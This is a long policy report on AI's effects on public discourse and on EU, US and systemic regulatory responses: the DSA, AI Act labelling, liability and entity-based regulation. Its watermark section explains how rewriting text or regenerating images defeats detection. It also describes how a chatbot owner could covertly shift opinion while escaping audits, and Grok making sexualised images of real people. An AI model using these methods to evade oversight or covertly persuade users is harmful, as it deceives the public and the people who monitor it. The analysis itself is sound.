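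The number of people who use a chatbot limits how far its owner can shift public opinion. A survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that about 4.3% of American adults used Claude in a given week in April 2026. If Claude's owner secretly promoted a policy and moved users' opinions by 1 percentage point, as in the eight-week experiment, national opinion would move by about 0.04 points. About half of American adults use some chatbot, so if every company pushed in the same direction, national opinion would move by half a point. That could decide a close election, but rival companies would have to cooperate or a government would have to give them all the same order. If half of adults used the same chatbot, its owner could have the same effect alone.

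Outsiders have a fair chance of catching a company that secretly adds arguments to its chatbot's answers, because researchers can ask the same questions every week and look for sudden changes. This method works less well if the company targets only certain users or leaves facts out instead of adding arguments.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The same persuasive skill can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them specific evidence against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

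AI can also improve conversations between people. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the issue.

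Like harmful persuasion, these benefits depend on people choosing to talk to a chatbot. Perhaps few people who believe in a conspiracy theory would discuss it with one outside a paid study. Chatbots can also argue for conspiracy theories, so the result depends on their instructions. The benefits may be more reliable when people look for information themselves, for example about county council candidates whom no newspaper has covered.

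### Why single answers look harmless

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes harm that builds up from many individually lawful practices, as with the million election texts. The board acknowledges that there is still little evidence of how such effects influence markets and trade, but its description fits much of what researchers have found about public debate.

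A voter who changes sides after chatting with an AI may have read only true statements. A reader who is satisfied with an AI summary saves time, and the newspaper loses a fraction of a penny. A writer who accepts an AI's suggestion gets a better story. None of these people has a reason to complain. The harm appears only when many such cases add up, which can swing a close election, shut a local newspaper or turn a mistake into common knowledge.

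The total effect is also difficult to measure. Velez and colleagues could detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations because they controlled the chatbot and could compare its users with similar people who used a normal version. When a company changes a real chatbot for all its users at once, there is no comparison group, and only the company has the records of what the chatbot told them.

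## Which rules protect public discourse from AI, and which have been proposed?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online services to examine their own effects on public debate and to give researchers some of the data they need to check the findings. Lawmakers finished it just before ChatGPT appeared and had social networks and search engines in mind, so how far it covers chatbots is still partly unclear. Other rules require labels on AI content or ban certain deepfakes, and American courts have struck down some of these rules.

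### From 45 million users to an audit

Suppose a video app becomes popular in Europe. The DSA then works roughly like this:

1. The app publishes its number of EU users every six months. Once the monthly average reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission designates it as a very large online platform. The same threshold applies to search engines.
2. Within four months, the company must assess the systemic risks that come from the app's design, its algorithms and the way people use it. It repeats this every year, and also before adding any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
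3. The company takes reasonable measures against the risks. It might recommend fewer posts from new anonymous accounts, label deepfakes or withdraw a feature.
4. An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks its compliance every year. The company later publishes the assessment and the audit, without the confidential parts.
5. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data about these risks. Those who meet some basic conditions can also collect data that is already public on the app.

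Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The Commission has used the third group of rules. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to counter coordinated manipulation of its recommendations.

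A weakness of the procedure is that companies assess themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-made likenesses of public figures. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding, and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a study that listed many risks, including manipulation of information, but found the platforms' countermeasures effective. The Meta case is a reason to doubt that general conclusion.

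### Where the DSA reaches further than the AI Act

Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA, unlike the AI Act, does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced services. Facebook stays in the DSA's top class when a more sophisticated social network appears, because membership depends only on the number of users. Under the DSA, a risk to an election also counts as systemic whether or not it affects the EU's market.

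This matters for the million lawful election texts that no part of the AI Act fully covers. If many of them circulate on Facebook, Meta has to consider their total effect on the election, whichever models wrote them. But each company assesses only its own service, so nobody has to assess the combined effect of texts spread over six platforms, hundreds of small websites and private messages.

The DSA lists broad categories of systemic risk but never defines the term. Critics summarised by Hacker and colleagues say this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the companies. Experts from different fields can also describe the same risk in incompatible ways. A security engineer who finds 50,000 fake accounts may call an election badly compromised, while a political scientist who finds no change in votes may call the same election safe. The DSA does not specify which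 measure a company should use.

### When is a chatbot a search engine?

Under the DSA, a search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites, and an online platform stores what users post and shows it to the public. Neither definition fits a chatbot that answers from its weights alone. If a voter asks which party would cut taxes, the chatbot does not search any website, and only the voter sees the answer.

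OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's web search had about 120 million users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the resulting duties by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is about fifteen months after OpenAI reported crossing the threshold for designation and about three months before France's next presidential election.

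By the time of the designation, ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only part of ChatGPT's EU user base, and that ordinary chat does not necessarily involve a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, so it may also treat ordinary chat as outside ChatGPT's designation.

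However, OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function among them. This matters because the experiments on persuasion mostly tested conversations, and a chatbot can argue for a candidate at length without searching the web. If the assessment doesn't cover chat, OpenAI could report thoroughly on how ChatGPT selects and cites websites but leave out how it might persuade voters.

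Even under the narrow reading, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows and consider how its citations affect news publishers. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the DSA's data rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for similar data.

### Recital 118 and the Digital Omnibus

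ChatGPT runs on models that the AI Act also covers, so OpenAI could face two sets of duties for the same risk. Recital 118 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 118*, is meant to prevent this. It places AI models and systems built into a very large platform or search engine under the DSA's risk-management framework. If the company complies with that framework, regulators should presume that it also fulfils the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless someone identifies a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover.

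For example, OpenAI could argue that a DSA assessment of ChatGPT's effect on elections also fulfils part of its AI Act duty to assess harmful manipulation. It could hardly argue this for the risk of a model escaping human control, because the DSA contains nothing comparable. The argument about manipulation would also be weak if the DSA assessment covered only search, because the recital applies only to the extent that a model is embedded in the designated service.

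Under the adopted Digital Omnibus, the platform rules still apply first. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole authority over AI systems built into these services, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so X or OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 national authorities. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to this arrangement, including law enforcement, border control and certain high-risk uses. The AI Office and the DSA's enforcers work in the same department of the Commission, which should make sharing evidence easier.

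Hacker and colleagues, writing about the Commission's original proposal, argue that putting the DSA first can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. Microsoft could measure how often the model behind Bing makes mistakes and still not know how AI answers change what people find. A social network that adds a chatbot cannot reuse last year's assessment, because the chatbot may change every risk that assessment covered.

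### Grok's images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and X published the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January 2026.

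On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted the special report that the DSA requires before such a feature launches (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, IT-Online reports. The extension may matter more for public debate, because the system influences which political posts people see.

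X had produced three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. One report mentioned child sexual abuse material but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If X may leave Grok out, any platform can narrow its assessment by calling a new feature a separate service.

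The AI Act was of little use at the time. Its duties for general-purpose models already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers. The Act's systemic-risk rules also fit the creation of sexual images of real people poorly, because less advanced models can produce them too. Lawmakers therefore added a specific ban, in force since 2 December 2026. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

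Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. This is persuasive for X, since a proper assessment before launch could have prevented much of the harm, and the investigation was still open in December. But the ban also covers a "nudify" app with 50,000 users, which is far too small to fall under the DSA's systemic-risk duties.

### Who must label AI content

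Article 50 of the AI Act requires a hidden mark that software can read and, in some cases, a notice that people can see. Of these two requirements, the Omnibus postpones only the hidden mark, and only for older systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
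| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | add a machine-readable mark to the output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if the system was on the market before August |
| Organisation that publishes a deepfake | disclose that AI made or altered it | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest | disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

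Fines for failing to mark AI output can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Tools that only help with standard editing don't need to mark their output, and an obviously satirical deepfake needs only a discreet notice. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to disclose it.

Under Article 50's exception for reviewed text, a campaign can publish thousands of AI-generated articles without a visible label if its staff read each one and take responsibility for it. The exception makes some sense, because a false article harms readers just as much if a person wrote it. But with this exception, voters will learn little from the labels about how much of what they read comes from AI.

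### How well the marks survive

A hidden mark can be a note attached to the file or a pattern in the content itself, called a *watermark*. A screenshot does not copy attached notes, and many platforms remove or ignore them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and it did so in the video's description.

Text is especially hard to watermark. One well-known method, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each one, and makes green tokens more likely. A checker that knows the division counts the green tokens G among all T tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, human writing should be about half green, and the score is:

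z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

A 200-token paragraph with 140 green tokens has a z of about 5.7, which fewer than one text in ten million would reach by chance. If someone then rewrites half of the paragraph, about 50% of the tokens in the new half are green, so the total falls to roughly 120 and z to 2.8. About one human text in 400 scores that high by chance, so a platform that labelled everything above that score would wrongly flag some 2,500 of every million human posts.

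Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression better, but they can still be removed. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that people can do this by adding noise to an image and having another model rebuild it. A forger can also avoid watermarks by running an open-weight image model without the marking software. Watermarks therefore help most with images that ordinary users share without meaning to deceive anyone, and least with professional disinformation. If readers learn to expect a label on AI images, an unmarked fake may become more convincing.

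### American deepfake laws and the courts

By the end of 2025, 28 American states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas passed the first in 2019 and made it a crime to publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Many other states require a label instead.

California passed two stricter laws in 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign advertisements, challenged both. One law banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content for 120 days before the vote. A federal judge suspended most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. The judge struck it down because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms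 from liability for what their users post.

The reasoning behind the first ruling would affect most laws of this kind. American courts do not deny a statement protection merely because it is false, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. If a law restricts political speech because of its content, the state must show that no narrower measure would do, and the judge thought that replies, fact-checks and existing defamation law might be enough. The judge also objected to California's labelling rule, which required such large letters on parodies that the text would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In January 2025 a federal court in Minnesota left that state's ban in place on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional.

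Sexual deepfakes are easier to regulate because they have an identifiable victim and contribute almost nothing to political debate. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Recognising collective harm

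The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium wants the EU to recognise collective societal risks as a separate category. It divides them into informational risks (what people can find out), cognitive risks (how they come to judge information) and behavioural risks (what design leads them to do). For example, an error in an AI search summary illustrates an informational risk, and a student who stops comparing sources after years of using such summaries illustrates a cognitive risk.

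Kommerskollegium asks the Commission to specify how the DSA's risk assessments should cover influence on behaviour, to apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently, and to improve regulators' access to data. It does not propose a new law, and it thinks existing alternatives are too narrow. For example, the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising covers targeted campaign messages but not a chatbot's everyday answers.

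Recognizing "cognitive risk" would change little on its own, because a company could write a paragraph about it and continue as before. Kommerskollegium compares AI with medicines, which regulators assess before sale without stopping innovation. A drug company has to compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, and AI companies could run the same kind of trial. When a company changes how its chatbot discusses politics, it could keep the old version for a random 1% of users, who would serve as the missing comparison group, and give researchers anonymous survey results from both groups.

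### Tests of political balance

Regulators or researchers could also test chatbots for political bias. Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters whose opinions matched particular parties, and asked how these voters should vote. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases. The test was convincing because the parties' own positions determined the correct answer for each profile.

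Most political questions have no correct answer. Anthropic, for instance, tests its models with pairs of requests, such as an essay in favour of each side's health policy, and compares how helpful the two answers are. This can detect a chatbot that writes eloquently for one party and refuses to write for the other. It does not determine what a balanced answer would be when one side's claim is false, and an auditor who demanded equal treatment in that case would make the chatbot less accurate. Publishing the questions and answers is therefore safer than setting a score that every chatbot must reach.

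### Paying for news and signing photographs

News publishers want AI companies to pay for the articles their systems summarise. According to the Pew figures, 100,000 searches with an AI summary send about 6,000 fewer visitors to other sites. If a visit earns a publisher 2 cents, the loss is $120, which a payment of about a tenth of a cent per search would cover. But companies that are forced to pay for news may drop it. After Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram. An AI company could likewise stop using Canadian newspapers, which would make its answers worse.

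Britain's competition authority proposed a milder option in January 2026, which would let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results. Large newspapers could then bargain for payment, but a small local paper would have less power because Google could easily do without it.

Provenance standards help verify real content rather than detect fakes. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera calculates a short code from a photograph and signs it with a secret key. Any later change to the picture produces a different code, and editing software can add its own signed record of what it altered. A newspaper could use this to show that a photograph of a minister taking a bribe came from a real camera, which would make it harder for the minister to dismiss it as AI-generated. But the signature proves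 little about the scene, because someone can photograph a fake on a screen. A 2025 California law requires large platforms to show such records from January 2027 and makers of cameras and phones to offer them from 2028.

### Who controls the regulator?

Critics of the DSA fear that an authority with the power to protect public discourse will end up controlling it. "Civic discourse" is a vague term, the Commission is a political body, and a fine of 6% of turnover would frighten any company. Even without an order to remove anything, a cautious company might suppress lawful posts about immigration or vaccines to avoid an investigation. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter warning Musk about X's duties under the DSA. The Commission said that Breton had not coordinated the letter with his colleagues, but the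 episode showed how an official could use the law to pressure political speech.

Defenders answer that the DSA's risk rules concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content. The European criminal law journal eucrim also describes this distinction. It is real but not a complete answer, because changing a recommendation system still changes which opinions people see. A better reply is that freedom of expression is also on the Article 34 list, so suppressing lawful opinions on a large scale is also a systemic risk that the platform must assess.

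The DSA's enforcement record gives the critics limited support so far. The US government has joined X's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission imposed that fine for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for anyone's opinions. Even without regulation, company owners would control speech on their services, as Musk did when he had Grok's political answers changed.

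Some of these tools would be much more dangerous than others in the hands of a hostile government. Data access, signed photographs and published test results let people judge for themselves, and such a government could do little harm with them. A duty to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" gives officials much more discretion. The EU could move enforcement of this duty from the Commission to an independent authority, and publish every letter in which an official asks a platform or an AI company to change what it shows.

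## Would regulating companies or whole systems close the gap?

The proposals so far mostly deal with one risk at a time. Competition law addresses computing power, trusted-access rules address frontier models, and the Digital Services Act addresses public debate. Lawmakers could also take a broader approach by extending product law to more kinds of harm, regulating the companies that build frontier models, or setting up a body to watch the whole AI sector, as governments did for finance after 2008.

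### A longer list of risks

The smallest change would be to rewrite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would remove its link to the most advanced models and its condition about the Union market. Until then, they want guidelines or a new recital to explain that effects on the market include effects on fundamental rights. They also want risk assessments under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act to explicitly address collective harms, such as systematic misinformation and large-scale discrimination.

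A provider would then have to consider the damage from its model's false answers even if older models made just as many mistakes. But it would still examine only its own model. Hacker and colleagues themselves distinguish four levels at which systemic risks can arise:

- **One model.** Hundreds of applications depend on it and repeat its errors.
- **Several models.** They fail in the same way, for example because their developers used similar training data.
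- **A model and a platform.** A social network spreads what its chatbot produces.
- **A model and an institution.** A police force uses a model that repeats old biases when it decides where to send patrols.

A longer list of risks works well when a provider assesses one model, or when a platform assesses its chatbot and network together. It works poorly for finding faults shared by several providers' models, because a provider cannot inspect its competitors' models. Hacker and colleagues do not propose a supervisor that could inspect them all. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) made a related criticism of drafts of the AI Act, calling product safety "fundamentally individualistic" because it mainly protects individual consumers rather than social and political institutions.

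### Making developers pay for harm

Product law can also work through compensation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for American states to copy. It declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. This would settle whether these models count as products, a question that courts have answered inconsistently for software. The draft defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

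To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and how thoroughly the developer tested it. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could count that against the developer.

Suppose a start-up builds a prescription checker on a frontier model and sells it to a hospital. A fault in the model injures a patient, causing $10 million in damages, and the court holds the developer 70% responsible, the start-up 20% and the hospital 10%. Under the bill's *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full $10 million from any of the three, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. The patient can therefore still be paid in full if the start-up is bankrupt. The bill also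 voids any contract clause that passes the developer's liability on to the start-up.

The bill depends less than the AI Act does on a model reaching the market. Its definition of a deployer includes a company that uses a model for its own purposes, so people injured by an internal model could probably sue, but a hospital that could not get access to the model would have no claim.

A more basic limitation of liability is that it covers only some harms, as Wachter (2024) describes for Europe in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but does not create claims for purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination. A companion directive might have covered some of these, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wachter also asks who should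 be compensated, and how much, if language models slowly erode common knowledge.

Many people with a valid claim would not bring one either. If an algorithm never shows someone a job advertisement, they do not know what they missed. The EU has had only 209 to 452 product-liability cases a year. Wachter also fears that companies will treat damages as a cost of doing business. She would make claims easier to prove, but considers audits, compulsory redesign and temporary bans more useful against harm to society.

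American law has similar gaps, since courts generally do not award product-liability damages for purely financial losses. The Future of Life Institute's bill mentions severe psychological harm and disruption of infrastructure, but only to define which models it covers and to describe the dangers developers should test for. It would not let a voter sue over misleading but lawful articles, or a start-up sue because it could not rent enough chips.

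### Regulating the company

Under *entity-based regulation*, duties apply to a company because of what it is and does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest a sample rule for the United States. The rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an example, and lawmakers could count spending on computing power instead.

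Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this trigger to a limit on training compute because it is easier to apply and will go out of date more slowly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a law with that threshold would have missed it. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A law that applied only once a model showed dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

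They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug manufacturers. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Frontier AI is closer to banking, because a developer keeps changing its models and much of the danger depends on how it runs them.

Regulating companies suits risks that arise before there is any product. A foreign government could steal the design of a new algorithm, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a developer could use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Two models that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for example if one can plan and act by itself and the other has secret biological data. Rules about individual models can miss all of these risks, but regulators can require a company to manage them.

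Ball and Ramakrishnan outline a range of possible duties without committing to particular ones. The lightest would require developers to disclose risky activities and newly discovered capabilities. Stricter laws could require a written risk plan, independent auditors or a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspections. Developers could report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to make their systems much more capable, so nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

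A developer might split itself into several companies, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious when only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

The proposal therefore assumes concentration and does not reduce it. A company could comply with every duty and still buy as many chips as it liked. The sample trigger would also not cover a cloud company that owned a tenth of the world's AI chips but developed no models. Lawmakers could add a trigger for chip owners, but those owners would need different duties, such as treating customers fairly.

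Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that rules for the largest developers will not be enough if cheap models become able to help people make biological weapons, and that they have no good answer for smaller developers. Persuasion already poses a similar problem, because extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

### Watching the whole system

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added to their checks of individual banks by setting up bodies, such as the European Systemic Risk Board, to look for dangers across the financial system. They also gave stricter duties to institutions they designated as *systemically important*, meaning that their failure could damage many others. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the largest international banks must have more money available to absorb losses, and it must be possible to close them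 down in an orderly way. Officials also run *stress tests*, in which they calculate which banks would survive a severe recession.

In an AI version, regulators could begin by asking banks, hospitals and power companies which models and clouds they use. Regulators would then look for suppliers that many of these organizations share and could not quickly replace. In a stress test, they might ask what would stop working if one cloud region failed for three days. If the test showed that a bank's main and reserve AI suppliers shared a cloud, regulators could require a backup on a different one.

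Parts of this system already exist in finance. In November 2025, European financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) found that no such regime yet designates providers of shared AI models as critical, although they would meet the usual criteria. The paper also warns that if every bank uses the same model to detect attacks, they will all miss the same attacks.

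Interest in oversight of this kind is growing. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked authorities in a letter to support the safe release of frontier models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning and response system for frontier AI as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests duties that increase with a company's systemic importance, together with support for newcomers.

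Kolt offers five principles for such oversight. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several methods that are unlikely to fail together, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to the worst possible outcomes. For example, a government could pay people to find flaws in AI systems, then secretly plant some flaws to see whether anyone finds them. Kolt's principles are for designing rules, so they don't specify who should own chips or have access to a model.

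### Where the comparison with banks fails

Because financial losses can be measured in money, officials can require a bank that would lose $20 billion in a stress test to hold enough capital to cover the loss. An AI company cannot hold a similar reserve to replace the public trust lost when its chatbot misleads people. Stress tests can work for cloud outages, but a test of public debate would require a reliable estimate of how millions of people would react to a change in several chatbots, which researchers do not have.

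Closing down a failed AI developer would also be different from closing down a failed bank. Officials can often sell a failed bank's accounts to another bank over a weekend. They could transfer an AI developer's weights just as quickly, but the buyer would need enough chips to run the models. The most likely buyers would be the hyperscalers, so the sale could increase concentration.

Some American proposals would copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, a practice that damaged public trust in 2008. It also notes that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset. A report on how well a new model can break into computers might be such an asset, so an AI regulator would need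 strong protection against spies and could publish much less than FINRA.

Designation has been difficult even in finance. American officials have not designated any company outside banking as systemically important for over a decade, and the last companies with that status lost it under the first Trump administration (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed to focus first on risky activities instead of individual companies (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance*, 2026). An AI regulator with the same power might also rarely use it.

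### The three answers compared

| Approach | Computing power | Access to frontier models | Public discourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended product law | Not covered: ownership of chips is not a defect in a model | Partly covered: people injured by an internal model may get compensation, but nobody gains access | Partly covered: each provider assesses its own model |
| Entity-based regulation | Not covered: the proposal assumes a few large developers | Partly covered: officials learn about internal models, but nobody gains access | Partly covered: duties apply to large chatbot owners, but not to small persuasion tools |
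| System-level oversight | Partly covered: officials can find shared dependence and require backups, but ownership stays the same | Partly covered: officials can notice a growing lead, but need other rules to widen access | Partly covered: officials can study combined effects, but have few ways to reduce them |

None of the three approaches fully covers any of the risks. System-level oversight comes closest because only it examines dependence on computing power and the combined effect of many models. It would still need competition law to change who owns the chips and published access rules to change who can use the models.

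### What experts expected to work

In 2024, before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists to rate 27 safety measures. They invited 303 people and analysed 76 complete responses. The experts judged each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious dangers to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. The share who thought that a measure would work varied with the risk:

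- reports of safety incidents and shared security information: 70–91%
- risk assessments before release: 70–86%
- independent audits before release: 62–87%
- protection for whistleblowers: 66–75%

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. They favoured outside scrutiny and had less confidence in measures that relied only on a company's internal processes.

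These figures probably overstate how well the measures would work in practice. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Only 7.9% of respondents, or six people, worked in industry. Experts who agreed that a measure would work did not necessarily want it, since the survey did not fully consider costs.

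Most of the popular measures would fit easily into entity-based regulation, because a company can carry them out. But the survey did not cover concentrated computing power or exclusive access, so it provides no evidence that the measures would reduce either. Some experts warned that audits alone might not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

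A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, and 25% to those of a start-up that spends $20 million. Large developers can also afford to send experts to every meeting where officials discuss the details of the rules. Rules written with their help could therefore keep competitors out.

OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 and promised that the framework would not lock "today's industry structure into law". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds nothing in the text to guarantee this. It compares the required audits and government tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier developers. The effect would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid for the audits and tests, and OpenAI specified neither.

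A high threshold is the usual answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees) or on the model's cost, abilities or impact (such as how many businesses use it). With Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, the start-up in the example would not have to pay for audits, but its largest competitors would. Duties could also increase in steps, which would make compliance less of a barrier for smaller companies. For example, a company at $100 million might only have to report incidents, while one at $1 billion would also need an audit.

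A high threshold spares newcomers, but it also exempts a small developer with a dangerous model and does not stop large companies from influencing the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, a government centre would work with developers, using figures they supplied, to develop ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan recommends published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, Khan adds, government staff could do the testing themselves instead of relying on auditors whom the companies pay.

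Liability rules can also protect large companies from competition. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no exemption for small developers, and it holds anyone who publishes a model's weights responsible for later changes they should have foreseen. A small American company might therefore stop publishing its models. Customers would lose an alternative to the large closed developers, while Chinese developers could continue publishing because American courts cannot easily reach them.

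### One regulator or several?

The three risks can make one another worse. A company with more chips can build a better model. If it keeps that model to itself, it can use the model to improve the next one and earn money for more chips. If it also owns a popular chatbot, it can influence what people read about AI regulation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes another link, in which AI-generated text fills the internet and makes it harder for newcomers to collect good training data, which strengthens developers that collected theirs earlier. These links are plausible, but nobody has shown that together they form a cycle that no competitor can break.

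Some remedies also conflict. Open weights reduce dependence on a few companies but let propagandists use the same models. A security agency may want fewer people to use a powerful model, while a competition authority wants more companies to have it. Regulators that don't coordinate could easily undo each other's work.

This is a reason for regulators to cooperate, but not to merge. Kolt quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator comes to prefer uniformity and to share the goals of established companies. A merged AI regulator would also have enormous power, because it would decide who got chips, who could use the best models and what counted as a danger to public debate. A government that took control of it would gain all that power at once.

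Separate authorities for competition, AI safety and online platforms, plus a small joint body to collect information and publish warnings, would be safer. The European Systemic Risk Board works roughly this way for finance. The joint body would need a legal right to data from companies as well as from other regulators, since a competition authority has little reason to ask how many hospitals depend on the same model.
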